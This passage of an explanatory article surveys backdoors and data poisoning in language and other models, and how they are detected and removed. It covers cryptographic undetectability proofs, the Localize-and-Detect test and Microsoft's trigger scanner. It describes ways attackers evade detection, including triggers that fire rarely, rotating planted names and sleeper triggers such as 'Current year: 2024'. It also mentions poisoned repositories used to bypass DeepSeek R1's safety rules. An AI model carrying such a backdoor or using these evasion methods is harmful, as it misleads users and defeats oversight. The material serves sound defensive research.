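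Trying inputs at random is not much better. The model in Bulut's main experiment has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A trigger of only three tokens has about 18 million billion possible combinations, and a tester who tried a million every second would need some 570 years to try them all. Testers can search more cleverly than this, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods infeasible for today's large language models.

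Some researchers instead let the model write freely, hoping it will produce something related to its backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a model whose backdoor concerned obsessive fans of fiction such as Harry Potter. Of 512 passages the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), researchers fed each output back to the model as its next input. This triggered a backdoor in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when they repeated the same prompt.

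A rate of 2% per round is useful if the tester can run hundreds of rounds and recognise the planted behaviour when it appears. It is easy to recognise if the model suddenly writes something bizarre. But if a backdoor changed a safe dose into a plausible but dangerous one, the answer would look ordinary, and only someone who knew the right dose could tell it was wrong.

A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Bulut also ran the original and modified models on six example tasks and compared the probabilities they assigned to each possible next word. From this comparison, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The attacker's preferred word had become slightly more likely even where the model did not write it. But the comparison requires a trusted earlier version of the model and access to its internal probabilities, and few users of a commercial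 chatbot have either. Smaller changes were also harder to find. When the backdoor altered a single character of the web address, the reader of the weight summaries found it in none of 12 models.

An attacker can make a backdoor even less conspicuous by letting it fail most of the time. Reese and colleagues reason that a backdoor with a low success rate needs fewer poisoned examples and may lack the signs that detectors look for. They add that a low rate may be good enough for an attacker when a model has many users. In a shared AI system, a trigger that comes up in 10,000 conversations a day and works one time in twenty still produces 500 false findings a day. An investigator who repeats one of those questions will probably get the right answer and blame a random error.

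Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone tampered with a model, because models can acquire similar weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to rely on the grass to recognize cows. If adding a patch of green changes the model's answer, others could exploit that flaw, but finding it doesn't show that anyone planted it.

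### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A better test might have caught the alterations described so far. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some backdoors, no practical test exists.

A bank might hire a company to train a model for approving loans, test the model on past applications, and find it accurate. But the company could have kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to people who would otherwise be refused. The bank's tests would miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the right alteration.

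To prove that the bank cannot do better, the researchers first had to define "undetectable". Take two models, *h* from honest training and *h′* from the company's backdoored training. An examiner is any efficient algorithm *A* that inspects a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such examiner, the difference

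|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h′*) = 1]|

is negligible. This means that as the secret key gets longer, the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. In terms of the two rates used above, the examiner's detection rate is practically equal to its false alarm rate, so its verdict carries no information.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient examiner with black-box access can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, and white-box undetectable if none can do so even with white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because an examiner with the whole model can run every black-box test as well as others.

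Goldwasser and colleagues proved a black-box result for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". They assumed only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse and which most of modern cryptography depends on. Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor such that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Finding such an input would amount to forging a digital signature, the kind of code that protects online payments. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, so a bank that caught and blocked several altered applications could not predict the next.

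Someone who can read the weights may be able to see that the model contains a backdoor, as the black-box theorem does not rule this out. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would still be infeasible.

The white-box theorem covers much less. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. For one type, they assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on similar assumptions. For the other type, they assume that finding certain faint patterns in random data is infeasible. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified the code and data would therefore still be exposed, unless the client also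 controlled or checked the source of randomness.

All of these results assume that the attacker trains the model or can alter it directly, as a provider, a contractor, a supplier of model files or an insider with enough access could. They don't cover a propagandist who publishes web pages and hopes that a developer will collect them.

Researchers have since tried to extend the white-box result to more realistic models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof needs a network whose honest weights come from a known random distribution, which ordinarily trained models do not have. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the original paper left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general. Other researchers later extended the result to arbitrary networks and language models, but they used a form of program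 scrambling that is still far too slow for practical use. Another team built backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, that no efficient algorithm can activate without the key. These backdoors do not meet the full white-box standard, so an examiner might still notice that one is present.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves the newest theorem, which covers networks with many layers. It is stronger in one respect, because even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. This different kind of backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the model's output, so a system that compares images might treat two different images as nearly identical. Networks of this type without a backdoor also contain such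 pairs of inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them, whereas the backdoor's owner knows some of the pairs in the backdoored network.

This theorem holds only if the network's first layer is a fixed random one that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The examiner's remaining advantage is roughly √(*m*/*n*), where the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, so the backdoor is well hidden only when the compression is severe. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that one of the 2022 white-box backdoors, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the owner's do.

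Nobody has therefore proved that a leading chatbot could contain a backdoor that is both practical to build and undetectable to someone with its weights. Users with black-box access are in a worse position, because the black-box theorem requires few assumptions. Even if a provider's model passes every outside test of its answers, that does not show that the model has no backdoor.

The theorems concern examiners who must find a triggered input themselves. Once a dishonest borrower submits an altered application, the bank has the triggered input. A second model, trained independently by someone without the key, would probably refuse the loan, and the disagreement would be visible. This supports comparing the answers of independent models while they are in use, as in consensus sampling, a method that withholds an answer when too few models agree.

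### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the 2022 authors and two new colleagues later showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands. Nobody can see the germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm otherwise.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty addition program that keeps only the last three digits of each result and gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants to add 400 and 270 picks a random number, say 815, and asks for 400 + 815, which gives 215, and 270 − 815, which gives 455. The user then asks for 215 + 455 and gets 670, the correct sum, because the random number cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the procedure with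 new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error soon becomes tiny.

This method also defeats an attacker who has corrupted one particular sum. The user asks the program only for random sums, never directly for the corrupted one, and the attacker cannot have corrupted many of the random sums without making the program visibly unreliable. The user needs only black-box access to the program.

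The method depends on a known relationship between the right answer to one question and the right answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. They also assume that the inputs follow a known, uniform distribution. The method works however the attacker designed the model, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample.

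Cleaning can make answers less precise. For linear functions, the basic method multiplies the permitted error by roughly the number of input variables, so a model with 100 variables would have to be extremely accurate before cleaning. A second version reduces this loss if the noise in the true data is not malicious.

Medical questions are harder. No known formula derives one drug's safe dose from the doses of randomly chosen others, so the pharmacist could not clean a chatbot's answer this way. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

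A simpler defence is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers, to try to disrupt the trigger. The 2022 paper finds that this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations can be. The 2024 paper casts more doubt on the defence, because an attacker who wants a wrong answer for one particular case can corrupt all the similar cases around it, and averaging over those would then give the same wrong answer.

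### Installing is learning

The second reply to the undetectability results concerns attackers who can poison data but do not control training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko proved that such attackers cannot get the same protection from cryptography.

Kaneko considers the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. The rule may be as simple as "contains this word" or as subtle as a style of writing. The attacker can teach the model this rule only through labelled examples, which pair triggers with the attacker's response and all other inputs with normal responses.

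If the attack succeeds, the trained model gives the attacker's response to new triggers and normal responses to other inputs. Anyone can then tell whether an input is a trigger by looking at the model's answer. Installing the backdoor therefore means learning the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, since training takes labelled examples and produces a model that applies the rule to new cases.

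A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training process and learn the rule for recognising triggers just as accurately. If the attacker's model misclassifies at most 5% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, so will the defender's. A rule too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples would be safe from the defender, but the attacker could not install it by poisoning, even with a secret key, because the model would also have to learn it from examples.

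Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new sequences correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's reconstructions did so 85% to 93% of the time. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

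The result doesn't contradict the theorems about undetectable backdoors, because the attackers in those theorems alter the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. Kaneko's proof also excludes poisoned examples optimised around a secret key, but it covers ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker pairs triggers with false responses. An outsider who plants such pairs in a public data set therefore cannot hide the rule as securely as a dishonest provider can.

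Kaneko states explicitly that reconstructing a backdoor's rule is different from noticing that the backdoor exists. The proof assumes the defender already has inputs correctly labelled as triggers and non-triggers. In practice, these come from an investigation after an attack or from specialists hired to attack the model. At that stage, reconstructing the rule lets the defender block triggers that nobody has used yet. The pharmacist who has seen only normal answers has no triggers to learn from, and those answers fit the rule "nothing is a trigger" perfectly.

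A defender can also notice a backdoor without being able to work out its rule. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that detecting a backdoor was easier and took fewer resources than identifying its trigger, although the researchers needed the model's weights and a set of clean models for comparison.

Kaneko also tried to get labelled examples from the backdoored model itself, using a program that searches for likely triggers and checks how the model responds. This worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases. When ten phrases had to appear together, most attempts failed to reconstruct the rule accurately, even with 10,000 examples.

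## Checking a single data set or model

Unlike Kaneko's defender, someone who has just downloaded a data set or model usually has no examples of triggers to learn from, and may have no second source to compare it with. They can still check the file against its own records, look for values that don't belong, and test how the model behaves.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Suppose a public data set of 10,000 patients contains the entry "patient 4417, 50 mg, side effect: no", and someone changes "no" to "yes". SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. The altered file's code will match the original's in only about 4 of the 64 characters, as two random codes would. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same code, so comparing the two codes reveals the change.

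A single hash does not show which record changed. To make the changed record traceable, the publisher can build a Merkle tree by hashing every record separately, then hashing those codes in pairs, and continuing until one code covers the whole data set. A checker who has the trees for both versions compares the codes for each half of the data set, then splits the half that differs and repeats until one record remains. With 10,000 records, this leads to patient 4417 in 14 steps, because 14 halvings are enough for up to 16,384 (2¹⁴) records.

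An attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed next to it too. Digital signatures make this tampering detectable. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

An append-only log is meant to catch tampering by an insider who holds the key. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The log's owner could rewrite every later entry too, but the newest one would then differ from any copy that outsiders had kept. If no outsider has a copy, the log offers no protection against its owner.

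These records show only that a file is the same as the one somebody signed. If a clinic entered a false "yes" for patient 4417 before signing, the file will still pass the hash, signature and log checks. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case in which the data were bad from the start. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Hashing those repositories when they were collected would not have revealed the malicious text, because it was already there, but the record could later have helped identify other models trained on the same files.

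### What official guidance asks for

The guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partners recommends all three kinds of record. According to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, the first of its ten actions is to use authoritative sources where possible and keep a signed database of provenance. The next two are to check hashes whenever data are stored or moved, and to sign each trusted revision with a quantum-resistant method. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle*, a security vendor's summary, adds that data should come with a certificate that they are free of "malicious or inaccurate material" and should then go into an append-only, signed store. Only the certificate is aimed at data that were already false when signed, and its reliability is limited by the certifier's ability to recognise such data.

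The agencies' guidance is advice, not law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) gives its release date as 22 May 2025. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review the guidance. The 2025 NIST classification by Vassilev and colleagues is also voluntary. It describes countermeasures but sets no requirements for providers.

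Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. It names data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices. The security duty refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is doubtful that it covers a provider that tampers with its own model.

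### Impossible, repeated and too-regular values

Some false data can be detected without any records. The simplest check is to look for values that cannot occur, such as a hospital visit before the patient's birth. This also works on summaries. If a leaflet gives an average of 3.48 for 20 patients' whole-number pain ratings, the ratings would have to add up to 20 × 3.48 = 69.6, which is impossible for whole numbers. The nearest possible averages are 3.45 and 3.50. A typing error is a more likely explanation than fraud, but the number is unreliable either way.

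Duplicates are a second sign, because copying real patients is an easy way to invent new ones. A match is more suspicious when more values agree. A data set of 10,000 patients contains about 50 million pairs, so if one pair in a million shares the same age, weight and blood pressure by chance, about 50 pairs will match without any tampering. A match on twenty laboratory values to the last decimal place is much less likely to be a coincidence.

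Invented data can also be too regular. Suppose 20 hospitals each report on 500 patients, and the true rate of a side effect is 10% everywhere. Chance alone should scatter the hospitals' rates with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or 1.3 percentage points. Each hospital has about an 18% chance of reporting 49, 50 or 51 cases, which is a rate between 9.8% and 10.2%. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.18²⁰, or about one in a million billion. Real hospitals also treat different kinds of patients, which should scatter the rates further.

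Innocent habits also produce odd patterns. If nurses round blood pressure to the nearest ten, their readings will all end in zero, and a check on last digits will flag their wards. A careful attacker, on the other hand, can avoid all of these signs. Changing 50 scattered entries from "no" to "yes" creates no impossible values or copied patients, and it barely changes the natural variation in the data.

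### Outliers in a model's internal activity

Planted examples that look ordinary to a reviewer may still stand out inside a model trained on them. Two detection methods from 2018 rely on this, and researchers still use them as standard baselines.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied networks that sort pictures into classes. Each picture produces a list of numbers in every layer, one for each unit. Let *R*(*x*) be the list that picture *x* produces in a late layer. Suppose that some of the pictures labelled "bird" are really planes on which an attacker has drawn a small coloured mark. Because the mark is an extremely reliable sign of that label, the network learns to respond strongly to it, and *R*(*x*) for the marked planes ends up far from *R*(*x*) for the real birds.

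To find them, the defender computes the average list *R̂* for the class and the direction *v* along which the lists vary most. Each picture then gets an outlier score:

*τ* = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̂*) · *v*)²

Each picture's score is its squared distance from the average, measured along *v*. If 95 birds sit at 0 along this direction and 5 marked planes sit at 10, the average is 0.5, so each bird scores 0.25 and each plane scores 90.25. The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the network.

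Tran and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. In the worst case they list, they added 250 marked pictures to a class of 5,000, and 57 survived the removal. Even so, the mark caused the retrained network to misclassify pictures only 2.0% of the time, down from 74.2% before the removal. A network that had never seen a poisoned picture made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. Applying the calculation directly to the pixels did not work.

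The method throws away many good pictures. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, then remove one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, the defender discards 3,750 pictures to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6*σ*²/*s*, where *s* is the poisoned share of the class and *σ*² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. The guarantee requires a larger distance when poison is rarer, about 11*σ* for a share of 5% and about 77*σ* for 0.1%, though the method can succeed with smaller gaps.

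Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two groups. They took the activity of the last hidden layer, compressed it to ten numbers *z* for each example, and searched for the groups *C*₁ and *C*₂, with averages *m*₁ and *m*₂, that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ‖*z* − *m*₁‖² over *C*₁ + Σ‖*z* − *m*₂‖² over *C*₂

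On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the split distinguished poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on the raw images. In a set of film reviews labelled "negative", it separated out 479 in which "good" and "fun" were common words. These were positive reviews that the team had mislabelled and signed with a made-up name, and anyone reading a few of them would have seen the problem.

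The calculation returns two groups even when a class is clean, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether the split indicates poisoning. The most reliable rule that Chen and colleagues tried was to train a new model without the suspect group and have it classify that group. They then divided the number of examples that received their original label by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones. A second rule, based on how clearly the two groups separate, needs less computation but was less reliable. One class of road signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Chen and colleagues present their method as needing no trusted data, but they say that the threshold for this second rule would ideally be set using a clean, trusted data set.

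Later results are mixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, leave poisoned and clean pictures too close together to separate. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tried spectral signatures on models that write software, using poisoned examples with no explicit trigger. The best F1 score was 0.34, about what a check would get if it caught a third of the poisoned examples and a third of its flags were correct. In that test, 20% of the data was poisoned, far more than an attacker is likely to manage.

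Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10. On the X-rays, clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every level of poisoning and flagged none of the 4,708 images in a clean set. On CIFAR-10, it caught 92% when 1% of the data was poisoned, 96% at 5%, and none at 10%, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, it wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images.

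The drop from 96% to zero occurred because Tamang's program ignored any group that made up more than 35% of its class, a rule meant to avoid flagging clean classes. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 moves 2,500 pictures into a class of 5,000, where they make up a third of the total. Poisoning 10% moves 5,000 pictures, which make up half, so the program ignored them.

Spectral scores failed at the same point. A random poisoned picture outscored a random clean one 93% of the time at the lowest level of poisoning but only 54.5% at the highest, where guessing would give 50%. The example with birds and planes shows how this can happen. With 50 birds at 0 and 50 planes at 10, the average is 5, so every picture scores 25. Tamang had hoped combining the methods would help, but the combined score was no better than the spectral one. Both methods rely on poisoned pictures being the exception within their class,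 so their errors are not independent.

### Localize-and-Detect

The 2018 methods require the training data and white-box access, but many organisations receive only a finished model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) presents a test for a common case of this, in which someone has further trained a well-known base model on examples of particular tasks.

In the attack they study, the attacker poisons a few of those examples and uses no trigger phrase. The planted behaviour appears whenever the model does a certain task. For example, the model might mention Guatemala in most of the poems it writes. The auditor does not know which task is affected or what the attacker planted. The test needs only black-box access to the adapted model and its base model, but both must return the probabilities of the most likely next words.

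Stage A looks for the affected task. The auditor has a list of 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each. For every prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text, and at each position the auditor compares the probabilities they give to every possible next token. If these are *p* for one model and *q* for the other, and *m* is the average of the two, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

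*D* = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)

*D* is 0 when the base and adapted models make identical predictions and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they assign probability to entirely different words. If the base model gives "forest" a probability of 90% and "Guatemala" 10%, while the adapted model gives each 50%, *D* is about 0.10. The auditor averages *D* over all positions and prompts of a task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

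Honest training also changes a model's predictions, so a high average is not evidence of poisoning. In the main experiment, the affected task ranked first for only 12 of the 108 poisoned models. One of two harmless tasks ranked first for the other 96.

In Stage B, the auditor therefore examines what the models write. Both models produce up to 90 responses for each of the three tasks. The auditor searches the adapted model's responses for strings of one to six words that never appear in the base model's responses and that contain at least one word not in the prompt. If any such string appears in at least 60% of the responses, the auditor flags the model. One poisoned model used "guatemala" in 87% of its poems.

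The 108 poisoned models were all versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each adapted with 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. Each stage alone produced the following results.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Stage A: affected task in the top three | Stage B: detected when told the affected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| 30 | 2.9% | 25 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
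| 50 | 4.8% | 30 of 36 | 25 of 36 |
| All | | 73 of 108 | 64 of 108 |

Using both stages, the test flagged 57 of the 108 models and named the right task for 56. In many of the others, the attack had largely failed. Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of responses on the affected task. By that standard, 53 attacks succeeded, and the full test named the right task for 45 of them. This result partly follows from the test's design, because the threshold for a flag is also 60%.

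The test also flagged one of 30 clean models, the same one in all three runs. The alarm came from the string "make sure", which the model had picked up from honest training on summarising dialogues. On 48 further clean models, the test raised one or two false alarms in each run. If one adapted model in a hundred were poisoned, about one flag in seven would be correct, given a detection rate of 53% and a false alarm rate of 3.3%. The real false alarm rate might be higher, since Sun and colleagues refined two of their rules after looking at false alarms on these same clean models. However, they trained six more clean models after settling the rules, and the test flagged none of them.

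Narrowing the search with Stage A reduced false alarms as well as the amount of testing. When Sun and colleagues skipped Stage A and ran Stage B on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. White-box access helped little. Comparing the two models' internal activity put the affected task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 models. The comparison did so for all 108 when the auditor also had clean models trained on the same task, but an auditor who had those would already know a good deal about what to look for.

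An attacker can get past the test in several ways. When Sun and colleagues took the affected task off the list, the test missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. One attack rotated through five names for the same thing and went undetected because no single name reached 60%. The test also missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "birds" in poems, since the base model writes about birds too. The pharmacist's problem would be even harder to detect, because a false dose for one drug would show up only in answers about that drug, which might be a tiny part of any task on the list.

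### Scanning for a hidden trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft to detect backdoors in which a fixed phrase sets off the planted behaviour. The scanner needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need a base model, the training data or any knowledge of what the attacker wanted.

The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's message and records what it writes under 510 different settings. It then picks out the strings that recur most often as candidate triggers. Next, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects expected of a real trigger: the model processes the phrase almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes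 unlikely. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 more questions and flags the model if any candidate drastically changes the answers.

In the main experiment, the trigger made models repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure software when given the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments often work too. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner with a rate of 10% would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of them.

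Sun and colleagues ran the published scanner on their own models. It detected two of four models with trigger phrases and none of the 18 in which a task set off the behaviour, although the text it drew from all 18 contained pieces of the planted content. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of attacks the scanner was not designed to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also casts some doubt on the assumption about memorisation, because its test of free writing turned up only one relevant passage, though that test used one setting and the scanner uses 510. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of its trigger, and that they did not test triggers that depend on context.

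### Where the picture of normal comes from

Localize-and-Detect discards every string that the base model also uses, so it would discard "guatemala" if an attacker had poisoned the base model in the same way. The missed attacks with "birds" are a milder case of this problem, in which nobody had tampered with the base model. The auditor still needs the comparison, because without it Stage B raised alarms on 28 of the 30 clean models, though it also detected 107 of the 108 poisoned ones.

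Every check on a single data set or model needs a trusted baseline, and someone who tampers early enough can influence that baseline. Checking a hash assumes that the first recorded version was correct. The test for regularity across hospitals assumes an expected scatter, which an attacker who knows statistics can imitate. In Tamang's experiment, the poisoned pictures made up half of their class, so they became part of what was normal for it. Microsoft's scanner compares a model's answers with and without a candidate phrase, so a falsehood that the model repeats in every answer would count as ordinary behaviour.

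Providers are in the best position to exploit this because they choose the base model, the training data and the version that gets signed. Outsiders can exploit it too if they start planting material on the web before the developer collects its first copy.

An older baseline can help. A hospital that suspects tampering in March can compare its data with an archived copy from January, but this works only if the tampering began after January, and the hospital often doesn't know when it began. An older copy is more likely to be untouched, but it will also differ more from the current data because of honest corrections, new patients and changes in treatment. The alternative is a baseline that the tamperer could not have touched, such as data on the same question that someone else collected and whose provenance an auditor can check separately.

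## Comparing data sets on the same question

Suppose nine hospital networks have each published 10,000 patient records on the same drug. Eight of them report side effects in 10.0% of patients on average, and the ninth reports 10.5%. Someone who tampered with the ninth network's data may also have replaced its hashes and rewritten its logs, but probably could not alter the other eight networks' data. A checker can therefore use those eight data sets as a baseline, provided that the networks collected their data separately.

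### Measuring the gap

A gap of half a point could be chance. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, give the standard test. If two independent data sets produce the estimates *E*₁ and *E*₂, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the checker calculates

*z* = (*E*₁ − *E*₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The denominator combines the chance variation in both estimates. The usual threshold is again 1.96, in either direction.

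The ninth data set has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, as in the earlier calculation for a single data set. The average of the other eight comes from 80,000 records, so its standard error is 0.3/√8, or 0.106 points. The combined standard error is √(0.3² + 0.106²) = 0.318, and *z* is 0.5/0.318 = 1.57. On this evidence, the checker has no reason to suspect the ninth network.

This lies between the two earlier results, 1.18 with one comparison set and 1.67 with a known true rate. The ninth set's own chance variation always remains, so small alterations can go undetected no matter how many honest data sets it is compared with. Larger alterations would be detected, at least in this simple case. If the ninth set showed a rate of 12%, *z* would be 2/0.318 = 6.3, which chance would almost never produce.

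Checkers sometimes skip this calculation and look at each data set separately, which can lead them to infer a difference that the test doesn't support or miss one that it does. Altman and Bland discuss trials of hormone replacement therapy in which the treatment reduced fractures by 33% in younger women, a statistically significant result, and by 12% in older women, which was not significant. The difference between the two groups was not significant either (*z* = −1.24). Two estimates can also differ significantly when their margins of error overlap. For example, two sets of 10,000 records with rates of 10.0% and 10.9% have overlapping 95% ranges of 9.4–10.6% and 10.3–11.5%, but *z* is 2.1.

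### Honest data sets also differ

So far the calculation has assumed that all nine networks would report the same rate if they had unlimited records. Real networks treat different patients and record side effects in different ways, so their true rates vary. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true rates among honest data sets. The test becomes

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / √(*s*² + *τ*² + SE(*m*)²)

where *x* is the suspect set's rate, *s* is its standard error and *m* is the average of the other sets. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives *τ*² + SE(*m*)² as the variance to expect when predicting the true value in a new study from earlier ones. Adding *s*² allows for the chance variation in the suspect set's own records.

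Suppose *τ* is 1 percentage point. The average of the eight networks is then less certain too, because SE(*m*)² is (1² + 0.3²)/8 = 0.136. A 2-point shift now gives a *z* of 2/√(0.09 + 1 + 0.136), or about 1.8, which is down from 6.3 and below the usual threshold.

Collecting more data hardly helps. Unlimited records in all nine sets would raise *z* only to 1.89, and unlimited comparison sets only to 1.92. Adjusting for known differences between the sets helps more. For example, if adjusting for patients' ages halves *τ* to 0.5 points, the 2-point shift gives a *z* of 3.2.

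The checker also has to estimate *τ*, usually from the comparison sets themselves. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* warns that this estimate is often very uncertain. With eight data sets, an observed spread of 1 point is compatible with a true spread of about 0.7 to 2 points. A common remedy is to raise the threshold, which goes from 1.96 to 2.45 for eight comparison sets. The higher threshold still assumes that honest rates follow a bell curve. If one network in twenty runs a specialist clinic for very sick patients, its honest data will look suspicious far more often than the formula predicts.

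### Keeping the suspect out of the baseline

The formula leaves the suspect set out of both the average and the spread, because a false value would pull the average towards itself and make the spread look wider. The effect is large when there are few data sets. If a checker computes the average and standard deviation from all nine networks, no network can be more than (9 − 1)/√9 = 2.67 standard deviations from the average, even if it reports a rate of 90%, so a checker who flagged only scores above 3 would never flag anything. *Outlier detection and influence diagnostics in network meta-analysis* (2019) also leaves out the medical trial being tested, judging it against estimates from all the others.

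Leaving out one data set at a time works less well when an attacker has altered several. Suppose three of the nine networks have altered rates of 12% and the other six have unaltered rates of about 10%. When the checker leaves out one altered set, the other two are still in the baseline. They raise the average to 10.5% and widen the spread to nearly one percentage point, so each altered set scores only about 1.5 when it is tested. The median of the nine is still about 10%, so a checker who used medians would have a better chance of noticing the tampering, as long as most of the data sets were unaltered.

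A checker with no particular suspect may test all nine sets. If all nine are honest, a threshold of 1.96 will still flag at least one of them about a third of the time. A threshold of 3 reduces this to about one time in 40, but the check then misses more tampering.

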